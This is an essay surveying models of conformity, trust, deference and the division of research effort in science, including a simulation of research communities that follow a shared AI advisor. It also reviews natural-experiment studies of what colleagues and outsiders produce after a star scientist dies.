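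Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, modelled people who allow for the possibility that others are conforming. Each turn, one person receives private evidence and publicly endorses one of two claims. She balances how likely she thinks the claim is against the share of her neighbours who endorse it, and nobody else knows how much weight she gives to each. If all her neighbours disagree with her and she puts 80 percent of the weight on accuracy, she dissents only when she is more than 62.5 percent sure. If she puts 60 percent of the weight on accuracy, she has to be more than 83 percent sure, and at 50 percent or less she never dissents.

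Someone who contradicts all her neighbours reveals a lot, because she must care about the truth and have good evidence. But such statements are rare. On average, people learn most from somebody whose neighbours are evenly divided, since she has no social reason to misstate her beliefs. Members at the edge of a star network are never in that position, because their only neighbour is the hub. In simulations with up to 20 people, the star network did worse than every other network tested and the ring did best. When a ring is close to consensus, each neighbour of a single dissenter has one contact who holds the majority view and one who doesn't, so both neighbours are free to say what they believe.

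Mohseni and Williams also proved that everyone in their model eventually believes and endorses the truth, whatever the network, provided that private evidence can be arbitrarily strong and that some people may care almost entirely about accuracy. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, researchers can stay wrong indefinitely. One difference is that people in the first model keep receiving evidence about both claims regardless of what they say in public, while those in the second get evidence only about methods that somebody uses. Mohseni and Williams's result therefore depends on a supply of evidence that neither social pressure nor a project director can stop.

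### Trust based on agreement or past success

In these models, one person's evidence or opinion has more influence than another's only if it reaches more people. Real scientists also decide whom to believe. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models researchers who treat a colleague's data as less certain the further her beliefs are from their own. Such a community can split into stable camps even though everyone wants the truth and can see all the data.

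One example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease persists after a short course of antibiotics. Allen Steere identified the disease in the 1970s. By the 1990s he was warning that doctors were diagnosing and treating it too freely, and angry patients were sending him death threats. Doctors on each side now discount the other side's studies. Few people could have better credentials on Lyme disease than Steere, so this case suggests that when people trust those who agree with them, even a prestigious scientist may keep authority only within one camp.

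People can also base trust on past performance. Zollman's survey describes Laputa, a framework in which people differ in reliability and gradually learn how far to trust one another. Even then, they can form groups that trust their own members and distrust everyone else.

Zhang and van der Schaar (2016), in *Reputational Learning and Network Dynamics*, modelled a network in which reputation decides who stays. Each member has a fixed quality, but the benefits it gives its neighbours vary by chance. The neighbours update their estimate of its quality and cut the link if the estimate falls too low. Well-connected members reveal more about themselves, so their neighbours judge them sooner. A good member that is unlucky early on can lose all its links, and then nobody sees the results that would have restored its reputation. This risk would apply to researchers too, although the model concerns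 useful exchanges, such as trade between banks, rather than beliefs.

A centralized network can therefore sometimes be the best one. If some members have very high reputations and the rest have moderate ones, it may help to put the first group at the core and the others at the edge, where they lose less from a few bad results. Readmitting excluded members often enough also reduces the harm. This is a reason for a research community to give failed approaches a second hearing after a set time, since a few early results may be mostly luck.

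### When deference is reasonable

A scientist often does well to defer to a more eminent one. Suppose an eminent scientist is right about 80 percent of questions of a certain kind, a junior colleague is right about 60 percent, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the odds in her favour are (0.8 × 0.4) to (0.2 × 0.6), or 8 to 3, so she is right about 73 percent of the time. The colleague also can't check every claim he relies on, because he doesn't have time. O'Connor and Weatherall consider it essential to science that researchers judge how reliable others' work is, and a good record is a sensible basis for that judgement.

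Deferring to a prestigious colleague can be sensible for an individual scientist but bad for the group. If everyone defers to her, the group is right 80 percent of the time. That is better than the 73 percent that nine independent colleagues would achieve by majority vote, but worse than the roughly 85 percent that 25 would achieve.

The weight of expert agreement also depends on whether the experts' errors are independent. If three eminent scientists with 80 percent records separately reach the same answer, the odds that it is right are 64 to 1. If two of them are former students repeating the third's opinion, the odds are only 4 to 1, although an outsider would still see three experts agreeing. A project leadership made up of one person's former students and collaborators may have this problem even if each of them is excellent.

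Prestige bias means giving a claim more weight than the evidence warrants because of who makes it. Deference to an expert becomes a bias when the expert's track record concerns a different kind of question, or when people count the expert's followers as independent sources. If deference also prevents the experiments that would have exposed a mistake, the mistake persists because it never damages the expert's record. Deference to alignment researchers can be biased in the first way, since they earned their records on less capable systems.

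### An AI system as the shared source

The source that everyone defers to can be an AI system rather than a person. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated communities in which scientists take advice from the same AI system. The epistemic monocultures they study are fields in which everyone does research in much the same way.

Each of 100 simulated research teams makes 20 yes-or-no choices about how to work. A team developing a drug, for instance, chooses how to screen molecules, which animals to test them on and how to run clinical trials. There are more than a million possible combinations, each with a score. The value of each choice depends on several others, nine in the main results, so a change that helps one team may hurt another. Modellers call this an NK landscape, where N is the number of choices and K is the number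 of others that each one depends on. If the combinations are places on a map and the scores are heights, a team can get stuck on a low hill, where changing any one choice lowers its score, even though there is a mountain elsewhere.

The AI can advise only on the ten computational choices. It finds the team with the highest score in the whole community and recommends that team's computational choices to any team that asks. In effect, this makes the current leader a hub for half of each team's choices. In each round, a team may copy its most successful neighbour, ask the AI, or try changing one choice within its own expertise. The team keeps a change only if its score improves.

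The results depended on how separable the computational choices were from the rest. Fazelpour and colleagues measured this by the share of dependencies that stay within the same half of the problem, counting each choice's dependence on itself. When the share was at least 0.8, low or moderate use of the AI improved the community's final average score. At 0.7 or below, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm, because the leader's computational choices often didn't suit a team that had made different choices elsewhere. The AI reduced the diversity of research practices in every setting, by 25 percent on average, but when the problem was separable, this loss often came with better scores.

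The AI gave communities substantial gains in the first tenth of the rounds, whether their teams had expertise in 5 of the 20 choices or in 15, so a short trial would have favored using it in both cases. By the end, the less expert communities had kept a small benefit, but the more expert ones had often fallen behind similar communities without AI. Convergence on the early leader's combination hurt the more expert communities more because their teams could otherwise have found good combinations themselves.

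Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to recommend the choices of a random team from the top tenth instead of always the leader's. This helped when the problem was separable, but otherwise it only gave teams a wider variety of unsuitable advice. The second was to tell each team which single computational choice to change, given all its other choices. This improved scores over a much wider range of conditions and, at low rates of use, kept practices as diverse as they were without AI or slightly more so. It worked better still when teams concentrated their own exploration on the choices the AI couldn't advise on. In a further test, the AI again recommended another team's whole set of computational choices, but picked the set that best suited the team asking. This did substantially better than the uniform version, so much of the benefit came from fitting the advice to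 the team.

Unlike real teams, the simulated teams can see at once whether a change has improved their score. Bad advice therefore wastes one round, while a real laboratory might follow it for years. The personalized AI also has perfect information about each team's situation and the effect of any change, although a version that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse. The model leaves out biased beliefs, competition to publish first and unequal access to AI, and it fixes in advance which choices the AI can advise on. Fazelpour and colleagues think that misleading advice would probably do more harm in practice than in their simulations. That seems especially likely in alignment, where researchers have no agreed score for checking whether copying the leader was a mistake.

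## Models in which a central director allocates effort better

In most of these models, communities go wrong because everyone moves to the same approach too early. A director with power over people and equipment can prevent this by ordering some researchers to keep working on a different one. She doesn't have to persuade them that it is better, or believe it herself.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who can judge the merits of every theory and tell every scientist what to work on. Suppose that at noon on April 23, 1787, an experiment by Lavoisier cut the probability of the phlogiston theory of burning from 0.51 to 0.49 and raised that of his new chemistry from 0.49 to 0.51. If every chemist worked on the likelier theory, they would all switch as soon as they heard the news. A monarch who wanted the truth would prefer to have some chemists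 working on each theory. Kitcher thinks it did chemistry no harm that Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston for longer than was probably reasonable. He also thinks geology was better off because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown it was impossible.

One reply is that scientists can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher answers that a scientist who wants true beliefs for herself has little reason to spend years on a theory she thinks is false. Doing so makes sense only if she cares about what the whole community finds out.

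### Exploration as a public good

Research results are often public goods, meaning that people benefit from them whether or not they helped produce them. A scientist who spends three years on an unpromising method loses that time if it fails, while all her colleagues benefit if it works, so each scientist would rather leave such work to someone else.

A flawed study can mislead a field for decades. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe a flawed but influential 1954 study that convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach. The field settled on acid as the cause of peptic ulcers, and Warren and Marshall overturned that consensus only in 1983.

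Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, studied this problem with a version of the bandit model in which people plan ahead. They found that people free-ride, but also found an opposing "encouragement effect". Someone may experiment more today because good results would lead others to join in, giving her more information sooner. In a common variant, where one success proves that the risky method is good, this effect disappears if everyone follows the same strategy. The group then gives up on the method at the same level of doubt as a lone researcher would, so a larger group runs no more experiments in total.

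*Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) uses simulations to challenge the view that scientists do best when left alone. It concludes that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve results. Wu and O'Connor then compared ways to do this. In models, stubbornness, confirmation bias, distrust between groups and sparse communication can all keep alternative approaches in use, but Wu and O'Connor consider several such mechanisms impractical or unethical to promote. One of the three measures they favour is for funding bodies to coordinate research topics.

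Scientists may not choose such an arrangement themselves. In FQxI's *Risky Business*, a 2026 article on caution in science, the biologist Carl Bergstrom says he doesn't want anyone looking over his shoulder, but also that scientists who govern themselves "won't choose the reward scheme that makes science most efficient".

### Dividing 100 researchers between two approaches

Suppose exactly one of two approaches, A and B, can work, and the probability that it is A is 60 percent. If n people pursue the approach that can work, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/25), which is 63 percent for 25 people, 86 percent for 50 and 98 percent for 100.

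If all 100 researchers back A, the likelier approach, their chance of success is 0.6 × 0.98, or 59 percent. The hundredth person on A raises that chance by less than 0.05 percentage points, while the first person on B would raise it by 1.6. A director should therefore move people to B until one more person would raise the chance of success equally on either team. By Kitcher's formula, that point is 50 + 12.5 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 55 people on A and 45 on B. This split raises the chance of success to 87 percent, a gain of 28 percentage points without any new researchers or ideas.

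The gain is this large because there are more researchers than one approach can make good use of. If each approach needed four times as many people for the same chance of success, the best split would be 70 to 30, which would succeed 41 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent if everyone worked on A.

### Credit as a substitute for orders

Competition for credit can also lead people to work on B. Kitcher imagined a community whose members care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Everyone on the successful team has an equal chance of winning it, so crowding an approach lowers each person's chance. With all 100 people on A, each has a 0.59 percent chance of the prize, while the first person to move to B would have a 1.6 percent chance. People keep moving until 65 are on A and 35 on B. The community then succeeds 86 percent of the time, almost as often as under an ideal director.

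In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens similarly argues that the priority rule, a custom scientists already follow, distributes effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society. Under this apparently harsh rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, however close others were to making it.

The incentive weakens when people agree too strongly. In the example, the prize-seekers all join A once they are all more than about 80 percent confident that it is the workable approach. A director who wants to maximize the chance of success keeps somebody on B until she is about 98 percent confident in A. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, thinks that when the priority rule works well, it keeps further resources away from fashionable ideas that already have too many people working on them, but he accepts that it may not work that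 well. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) adds that the rule discourages people from repeating studies, so the case for it depends on how reliable first findings are. A director could assign someone to repeat the studies.

Credit may also fail to divide researchers well if an approach achieves little until enough people work on it. Suppose A and B each reach their full potential with 30 people, but the first few accomplish almost nothing. With everyone on A, each person has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. By another of Kitcher's formulas, someone who moved alone to B would have only a 0.13 percent chance, so nobody moves, even though a 60–40 split would be certain to succeed. But if the head of a laboratory moved ten people together, each would have a chance of about 1 percent. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. This is a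 reason to have many laboratory heads who can each back a different approach, but not a reason to have one director for everybody.

Kleinberg and Oren argue in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that a community may produce more when some researchers get a disproportionate share of the credit. In the example, this could happen if everyone gives A a 90 percent chance and therefore works on it, but a star scientist among them will get 60 percent of any credit. Each of the other 99 can expect 0.36 percent of a prize by staying on A and 0.39 percent by working alone on B. The star therefore deters someone from staying on A, and that person's move to B makes the community more diverse.

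A project that controls pay could also use rewards instead of orders. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu 2023) shows that a group can explore efficiently if the person who makes the breakthrough gets a different share from the others, even if nobody can see how hard their colleagues work. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) found that "mavericks", who avoid what others have already tried, are another source of exploration. In the paper's simulations, they also made the more conventional researchers around them more productive.

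### What a director has to get right

The ideal director in the example is calibrated, meaning that when she gives approaches a 60 percent chance of working, about 60 percent of them do. The table shows what happens when she, or everyone else, is too confident. The true probability that A is workable is 60 percent in every row.

| Who decides | People on A | People on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
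| Researchers who all back the likelier approach | 100 | 0 | 59% |
| Researchers who follow their own opinions, 30 of whom prefer B | 70 | 30 | 84% |
| Prize-seekers who put A at 60% | 65 | 35 | 86% |
| Prize-seekers who put A at 95% | 100 | 0 | 59% |
| Director who puts A at 60% | 55 | 45 | 87% |
| Director who puts A at 95% | 87 | 13 | 74% |
| Director who ignores the evidence and splits evenly | 50 | 50 | 86% |

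An overconfident director does better than an equally overconfident community, because she still sees some value in a small team on B. But she does worse than a community whose members disagree. If 30 people already prefer B and she moves 17 of them to A, she cuts the chance of success from 84 to 74 percent. The case for a central director is therefore strongest in a field that has already reached a consensus.

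An obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities in advance. Kitcher replies that they idealize the rough judgements scientists already make about whether too many people are working on something. The example gives him some support, since an even split that uses no evidence does almost as well as the best one. If A had a 95 percent chance, however, the even split would succeed 86 percent of the time and the best split 94 percent.

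A director's willingness to fund an approach she doubts matters more here than the precision of her judgement. A director who correctly gives A a 60 percent chance but funds only A succeeds 59 percent of the time, no more often than researchers with no director. Assigning a token team of five to B raises this only to 66 percent. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, went much further than a token effort and pursued several methods of producing bomb material in parallel.

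A director in a hurry may have a good reason to concentrate effort, though. In Kitcher's model of rival theories, a community that puts everyone on the right theory gains more than one that divides its effort, but loses just as much if it picks the wrong theory. Suppose one theory has a 60 percent chance of being true and its rival 40 percent, and a true theory has a 90 percent chance of overcoming its current problems. Dividing the work is then better unless success with everyone on the right theory is worth at least 4.5 times as much as success with a divided community. If the chances are 95 and 5 percent, dividing is never better. An overconfident director who is racing a competitor might therefore see no reason to divide the work.

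Splitting the workforce also helps only if each team can succeed without the other. If B needs a component that only a successful A could supply, the 45 people on B contribute nothing, and the project succeeds 53 percent of the time, less often than if everyone had worked on A. Splitting also lowers the chance of success if an approach needs more than half the workforce. Under Kitcher's formula for approaches that need many people, with full potential reached only at 100 people, the 55–45 split succeeds 51 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when everyone works on A.

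No division between A and B protects against an error they share. Both might assume, for instance, that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. If there is a 20 percent chance that a shared assumption is false, so that neither approach works, the chance of success with the 55–45 split falls from 87 to 69 percent. A third approach, C, that works in exactly those cases would raise it to 75 percent, with 44 people on A, 34 on B and 22 on C. But the director may not know that C exists if she chose only advisers who share the assumption.

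Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer, which alignment researchers can't count on. Suppose the unworkable approach has a one in five chance of passing the project's tests, and the director picks at random if both pass. With the 55–45 split, she adopts the workable approach 78 percent of the time and the unworkable one 11 percent of the time.

Finally, the director has to hear what her team leaders really think. Suppose she initially puts A at 60 percent and asks them for their views. She treats each favourable report on A as independent evidence that doubles the odds, but the team leaders know she prefers A and repeat her opinion, so nobody learns anything new about either approach. After three such reports she puts A at 92 percent and leaves 19 people on B, which reduces the chance of success to 79 percent. After six, she puts A at almost 99 percent and closes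 B.

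## Natural experiments on what colleagues lose when a star is gone

A director who shuts down a rival approach can do a lot of harm, but a strong leader may also make her colleagues more productive. If so, weakening or replacing her would sacrifice some of that productivity. Comparing her colleagues with other scientists wouldn't show how large the loss is, because good scientists tend to choose each other as colleagues. Economists have instead studied what happens to scientists who suddenly lose a colleague.

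### Coauthors of biomedical stars

The best-known example is *Superstar Extinction*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010). They started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, identified by funding, citations, patents and honours. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003 while aged 67 or younger and still active in research. Azoulay and colleagues excluded 136 whose deaths were foreseeable, which left 112. On average, these stars died at 57 and had 47 coauthors on medical school faculties.

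Azoulay and colleagues matched almost every coauthor of a star who died to a coauthor of a living star, with a similar career age, publication record and history of collaboration. They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. After a star's death, coauthors' output fell by 8.2 percent relative to the matched group. Their output of papers written without the star still fell by 5.3 percent, so missing joint papers explain only part of the loss. The gap took three or four years to become statistically significant and showed no sign of closing, which seems inconsistent with temporary grief. When the researchers assigned invented dates of death to the living stars, they found no effect.

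The loss is modest for each coauthor, but if 47 coauthors each lose 5.3 percent of their output, the total is equivalent to the full output of 2.5 of them. The estimate shrank as the study developed, from 8–18 percent in a 2007 draft with 137 stars to 5–10 percent in a 2008 draft with 161.

The reason for coauthors' losses matters as much as their size. If a star mainly steered grants towards friends, her death moves the money to other people, and science as a whole may lose little. If she supplied ideas, nobody gains when those ideas stop. Different coauthors would lose under each explanation, so Azoulay and colleagues compared groups of coauthors. Their estimates, converted into percentages, imply the following changes.

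| Group of coauthors | Change in output | Change for other coauthors | Evidence of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics most similar to the star's (top quarter) | −17% | −6% | Borderline |
| Star among the most cited quarter | −11% | −3% | Weak |
| Only ever in the middle of the author list on joint papers | +1% | −9% | Weak |
| Star among the best funded quarter | −9% | −7% | None |
| Star among the most central quarter in the coauthor network | −9% | −6% | None |
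| Former student or postdoctoral researcher of the star | −3% | −8% | None |
| Same institution as the star | −5% | −9% | None |
| Joint paper in the star's last three years | −10% | −8% | None |

This pattern suggests that coauthors lost a source of ideas. Those who worked on similar topics lost the most, and a star's citations seemed to matter more than her funding. People in the middle of an author list, who may hardly have met the star, lost nothing. Azoulay and colleagues describe the coauthors as an "invisible college", a group that shares an interest in a narrow area and declines permanently without its star.

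The evidence against favouritism is weaker than the table suggests. Azoulay and colleagues also found no larger loss among coauthors of stars who had recently sat on a review panel at the National Institutes of Health, but only about five of the 112 stars had done so. The estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with an extra loss of 8 percent. They also couldn't rule out that stars had helped their coauthors by influencing journal editors.

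### Helpful scientists and lone wolves

Productive scientists don't necessarily help other researchers. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, measured productivity and helpfulness separately among immunologists. For helpfulness, he counted how often others thanked them in the acknowledgments of 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*. He classed scientists as helpful if they were in the top fifth for acknowledgments in any year, and as productive if they ever reached the top 5 percent for citations and for publications weighted by journal.

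Of 149 immunologists who had died, 35 were both productive and helpful ("all-stars"), 28 were only helpful ("mavens"), 17 were only productive ("lone wolves") and 69 were neither. Oettl matched each to a similar immunologist who was still alive.

After an all-star died, her coauthors' average annual output without her, weighted by journal, rose from 8.26 to 11.25. The output of the matched scientists' coauthors rose from 8.26 to 13.94, ending 2.69 higher than that of the all-stars' coauthors. The output of mavens' coauthors was 0.85 below that of their comparison group, and the output of lone wolves' coauthors was 1.76 above that of theirs.

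After adjusting for career stage and other differences, Oettl estimated that coauthors lost 16 percent when an all-star died and 14 percent when a maven died, relative to the change when an ordinary immunologist died. He couldn't distinguish the effect of a lone wolf's death from that of an ordinary immunologist's. The losses were in the quality of coauthors' papers, not the number. They were larger when the dead scientist had offered criticism and advice than when she had supplied materials or technical help.

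If Oettl is right, much of what colleagues gain from a star doesn't depend on her power over them. A research leader can criticize a draft without controlling its author's budget, so a project could limit her control over resources and still get her advice.

Oettl's sample included only 17 lone wolves, though, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect. He concedes that authors may also thank people because they are powerful, and about three of the 35 all-stars had edited the journal whose acknowledgments he used, compared with none of the mavens or lone wolves. He also couldn't always tell sudden deaths from expected ones, but this probably makes his estimates too low, since coauthors who expected a death had time to prepare.

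### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934, universities had lost 13.6 percent of their physicists, 13.1 percent of their chemists and 18.3 percent of their mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among them. Some departments lost several people and others lost nobody. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) used these differences to study the scientists who stayed, with data on all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938.

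He found no sign that losing colleagues in the same department made scientists less productive, even when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), concludes that even very high-quality scientists didn't affect the productivity of their local peers. The departments still suffered, because they lost the future work of the dismissed scientists, many of whom were among the best in their fields. The biomedical results are similar, since coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere.

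Scientists who lost a coauthor did become less productive. In the 2009 draft, Waldinger estimated the drop at about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry for a coauthor of average quality, and more for a better one. The drop appeared only among those who had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years. In *Superstar Extinction*, by contrast, coauthors with no joint paper in the star's last three years still became about 8 percent less productive.

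One possible reason for this disagreement is that dismissed scientists, unlike those who died, could stay in contact with their colleagues. Many found work abroad, and Waldinger notes that researchers of the period often discussed their work in letters. A former collaborator in Germany might have kept receiving ideas by post after joint experiments became impossible.

Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* describes the quality of a university's faculty as very important for the outcomes of its doctoral students, but not for the productivity of its professors. The suggested reason is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university. This is consistent with the small loss among former students in the biomedical data, who were already faculty members with contacts of their own. A research project that hires mostly recent graduates would probably depend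 more on its senior scientists than a department of established professors does.

### Attracting other researchers

A star may also improve a department by changing who joins it. In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl studied what happens when a university department hires a star. The scientists already there became no more productive overall, because gains among those working in areas related to the star's offset losses among the rest. The main benefit was better recruits afterwards, especially at mid-ranked institutions.

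Moser, Voena and Waldinger found a similar pattern in the United States in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*. They compared American patenting in the research fields of chemists who had fled Germany with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, mostly because new researchers entered rather than because existing researchers became more productive.

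Studies of existing coauthors don't measure the benefit of attracting new researchers, so they may underestimate a star's value. But attracting researchers also affects which ideas a field pursues. Recruits who join a department to work on the star's approach may make the department stronger and also less likely to explore alternatives.

### Losing a working partner

Azoulay and colleagues predicted that the death of a "humdrum" coauthor would do less damage than the death of a star. Evidence from industry suggests that losing an ordinary partner can do harm too. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used tax and patent records covering every American patent inventor from 1996 to 2012. They used a difference-in-differences design to study the co-inventors of 4,714 people who died at or before the age of 60. Eight years later, the death had reduced the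 survivors' earnings by 4 percent and their citation-weighted patents by 15 percent.

Jaravel and colleagues found that the effect came from close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to each other by working together. A survivor who hires someone equally talented can still lose years of shared experience. The study ruled out disruption to the firm and the loss of a wider network. Most inventors aren't stars, and benefits passed down from more accomplished inventors were not the main explanation.

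In *Superstar Extinction*, by contrast, people who had written ten or more papers with the star lost only slightly more than those who had written one or two. Their output on papers without the star may even have risen by about 6 percent, perhaps because they found new partners, but this estimate is very imprecise. The two studies may have measured different relationships. The average biomedical coauthor hadn't published with the star for nine years, so most of these pairs were no longer working together.

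Newer evidence suggests that lost ideas and lost skills both matter, but to different people. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) follows the coauthors of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. It measures the distance between two scientists' expertise by comparing the journals each published in, counting two journals as close if their articles cited similar sets of other journals.

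The comparison group was the coauthors at a middle distance, who published about as much as before. Relative to them, the closest 40 percent produced 11 percent fewer papers, and their output fell by 18 percent when Si and Wang weighted papers by journal. The most distant 15 percent produced 13.5 percent fewer papers but had no significant loss of quality. Si and Wang argue that close colleagues lost a source of ideas, while distant ones lost skills that were hard to replace. For instance, a statistician who collaborates with a cell biologist may be unable to finish a paper without the biologist.

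The result for distant coauthors is less certain than the one for close coauthors, because a formal test couldn't confirm that the closest and most distant coauthors both lost more papers than those in between. Si and Wang identified their stars partly by searching for people who published more than 20 papers in a year and then abruptly stopped, so the sample consists of extraordinarily prolific scientists.

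### People outside the star's circle

Coauthor studies only cover people who worked with the star, so they leave out researchers whose proposals she rejected and those who chose another field to avoid competing with her. If she favoured her friends, her coauthors are the people most likely to have benefited. Their losses could at best show that she had done them favours, not how much those favours had harmed her rivals.

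Outsiders could also gain or lose a lot in total without the change being noticeable in any one person's record. When an average biomedical star dies, her 47 coauthors together lose the equivalent of 2.5 researchers' output. If her death allowed 500 outsiders to produce half a percent more each, their gains would cancel that loss. Even then, the field might be working on quite different ideas, which a count of papers wouldn't show.

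Coauthors keep the techniques they learned from a star after she dies, so the fall in their output may understate how much she helped them over her career. But the studies can't show what the coauthors would have achieved if they had spent those years on another approach.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang recognized that another group might slowly expand to replace a dead star's circle, and that this would make their results support Planck. Testing this meant following everyone in a subfield, including people who had never worked with the star. Azoulay and colleagues did this in a 2019 study and found that after a star died, collaborators published less in the subfield and outsiders published more.

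## Natural experiments on what outsiders do after a star dies

The 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues starts with 12,935 elite American life scientists, chosen by criteria similar to those used in *Superstar Extinction*. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

### Drawing the boundaries of a subfield

Azoulay and colleagues grouped papers into subfields by topic rather than by who cites whom, because grouping by citations might have left out newcomers who ignored the star's work, and those were the people they were looking for. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, has a tool that finds similar papers by comparing the words in their titles and abstracts and the keywords that professional indexers give them. Azoulay and colleagues ran it on papers from the last five years of each star's life on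 which she was the last author, the position that biomedical researchers reserve for the head of the laboratory. Each of these papers, together with the similar papers the tool found, forms one subfield.

Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist in San Francisco, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. One of his last papers was a 1998 article in *Science* on how yeast forms spores. The tool found 72 papers related to it, and only eight included a past or present collaborator of his as an author. The 452 stars had 3,076 such subfields between them, and the average subfield contained 76 papers by the time its star died.

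For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues used 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. They looked for papers that had appeared in the same journal and year as the dead star's paper, had a similar number of authors and citations, and had a living star of about the same age as last author. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was an article on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, a biophysicist who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. They then compared the two groups of subfields using difference-in-differences. Publications in both groups had followed similar trends before the deaths.

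### Collaborators leave and others arrive

Azoulay and colleagues counted anyone who had ever published with the star as a collaborator and excluded the star's own papers. After a death, collaborators' papers in the subfield fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, which fits the losses earlier studies found among coauthors. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so for every 100 papers, the subfield lost about two from collaborators and gained about eight from other people. The total rose by 5.2 percent, but this estimate is so imprecise that the total may not have changed.

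Funding shifted in the same direction. The number of National Institutes of Health grants supporting collaborators' papers fell by 23 percent, while the number supporting non-collaborators' papers rose by 12 percent. These changes grew over the years, so they don't look temporary.

The data identify authors only if they worked at American medical schools or held grants from the National Institutes of Health. A star's collaborators in other countries or in industry therefore count as non-collaborators. If these collaborators also published less after she died, the true increase among people who had never worked with her was more than 8.6 percent.

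The increase was concentrated in papers that other scientists later cited heavily. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper against all biomedical papers from the same year. Their estimates, converted into percentages, are as follows.

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in non-collaborators' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
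| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The last is large, but non-collaborators had published an average of only 1.3 such papers per subfield before the star died, so a 38 percent increase amounts to less than one extra paper in most subfields. Citations measure attention rather than correctness, and a paper that brings one field's methods into another may attract citations from both, which could account for some of the difference.

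### What the newcomers work on

Most of the additional papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. In Azoulay and colleagues' online appendix, papers by established scientists with no earlier work in any of the star's subfields rose by 12 percent. Papers by the star's direct competitors, who had done a substantial part of their work there, did not rise.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, as the increase came only from papers whose topics were closest to the star's own. But Azoulay and colleagues found that the number of papers citing nothing from within the subfield rose by 14 percent, while the number citing at least some of its earlier work did not rise. Papers that never cited the star increased by 16 percent and papers that did cite her by 8 percent, so some of the newcomers were building on her work. The new papers also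 tended to cite more recent research.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the newcomers brought forward new ideas without necessarily replacing the old ones. They used an index of how far a paper displaces the work it was based on. The index runs from −1, when every later paper that cites the paper also cites some of that earlier work, to 1, when none does. If three of ten later papers cite none of the earlier work and seven cite some of it, the index is (3 − 7)/10, or −0.4. After a star died, the increase in newcomers' papers was largest among those scoring between about −0.5 and −0.1, and there was no increase at either extreme.

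Some of the newcomers later became stars themselves. About a fifth of the elite scientists joined the elite on a clear date, when they were elected to a national academy or appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder. Papers by people who had not yet received one of these honours, but later did, rose by 23 percent, compared with 7 percent for people who never did. Azoulay remarked in the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) that the contributors who are blocked today will later block others.

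### Deterrence or gatekeeping

Azoulay and colleagues reject the idea that newcomers enter a field after a star's death because the star can no longer block them. Hardly any of the stars were in a position to block anyone. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that reviews grant proposals for the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited a journal. Excluding these six hardly changed the results. The count may depend on the definition, since *Superstar Extinction* found about five recent panel members among only 112 stars, but on either count the great majority held no such post. Azoulay and colleagues therefore infer that outsiders were deterred and stayed away of their own accord.

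Formal posts don't capture all gatekeeping, though, because journals also rely on anonymous referees and departments ask eminent scientists whom to hire. The study has no data on refereeing or hiring advice, so it can rule out gatekeeping by panel members and editors but not by referees and advisers.

To test for deterrence, Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields at the median of several measures and estimated the effect of a star's death in each half. For coherence and collaborators' power, they used only the subfields of stars with above-median citations.

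| Measure | Rise in non-collaborators' papers, above the median | Rise, below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 13% | 4% |
| Star's publications | 12% | 6% |
| Star's grant money | 18% | 1% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 13% | 7% |
| Similarity of the subfield's topics | 7% | 22% |
| Share of references that stay within the subfield | 10% | 17% |
| Tightness of the coauthor network | 7% | 14% |
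| Editorials by the star's collaborators | 9% | 16% |
| Collaborators on grant panels | −8% | 14% |
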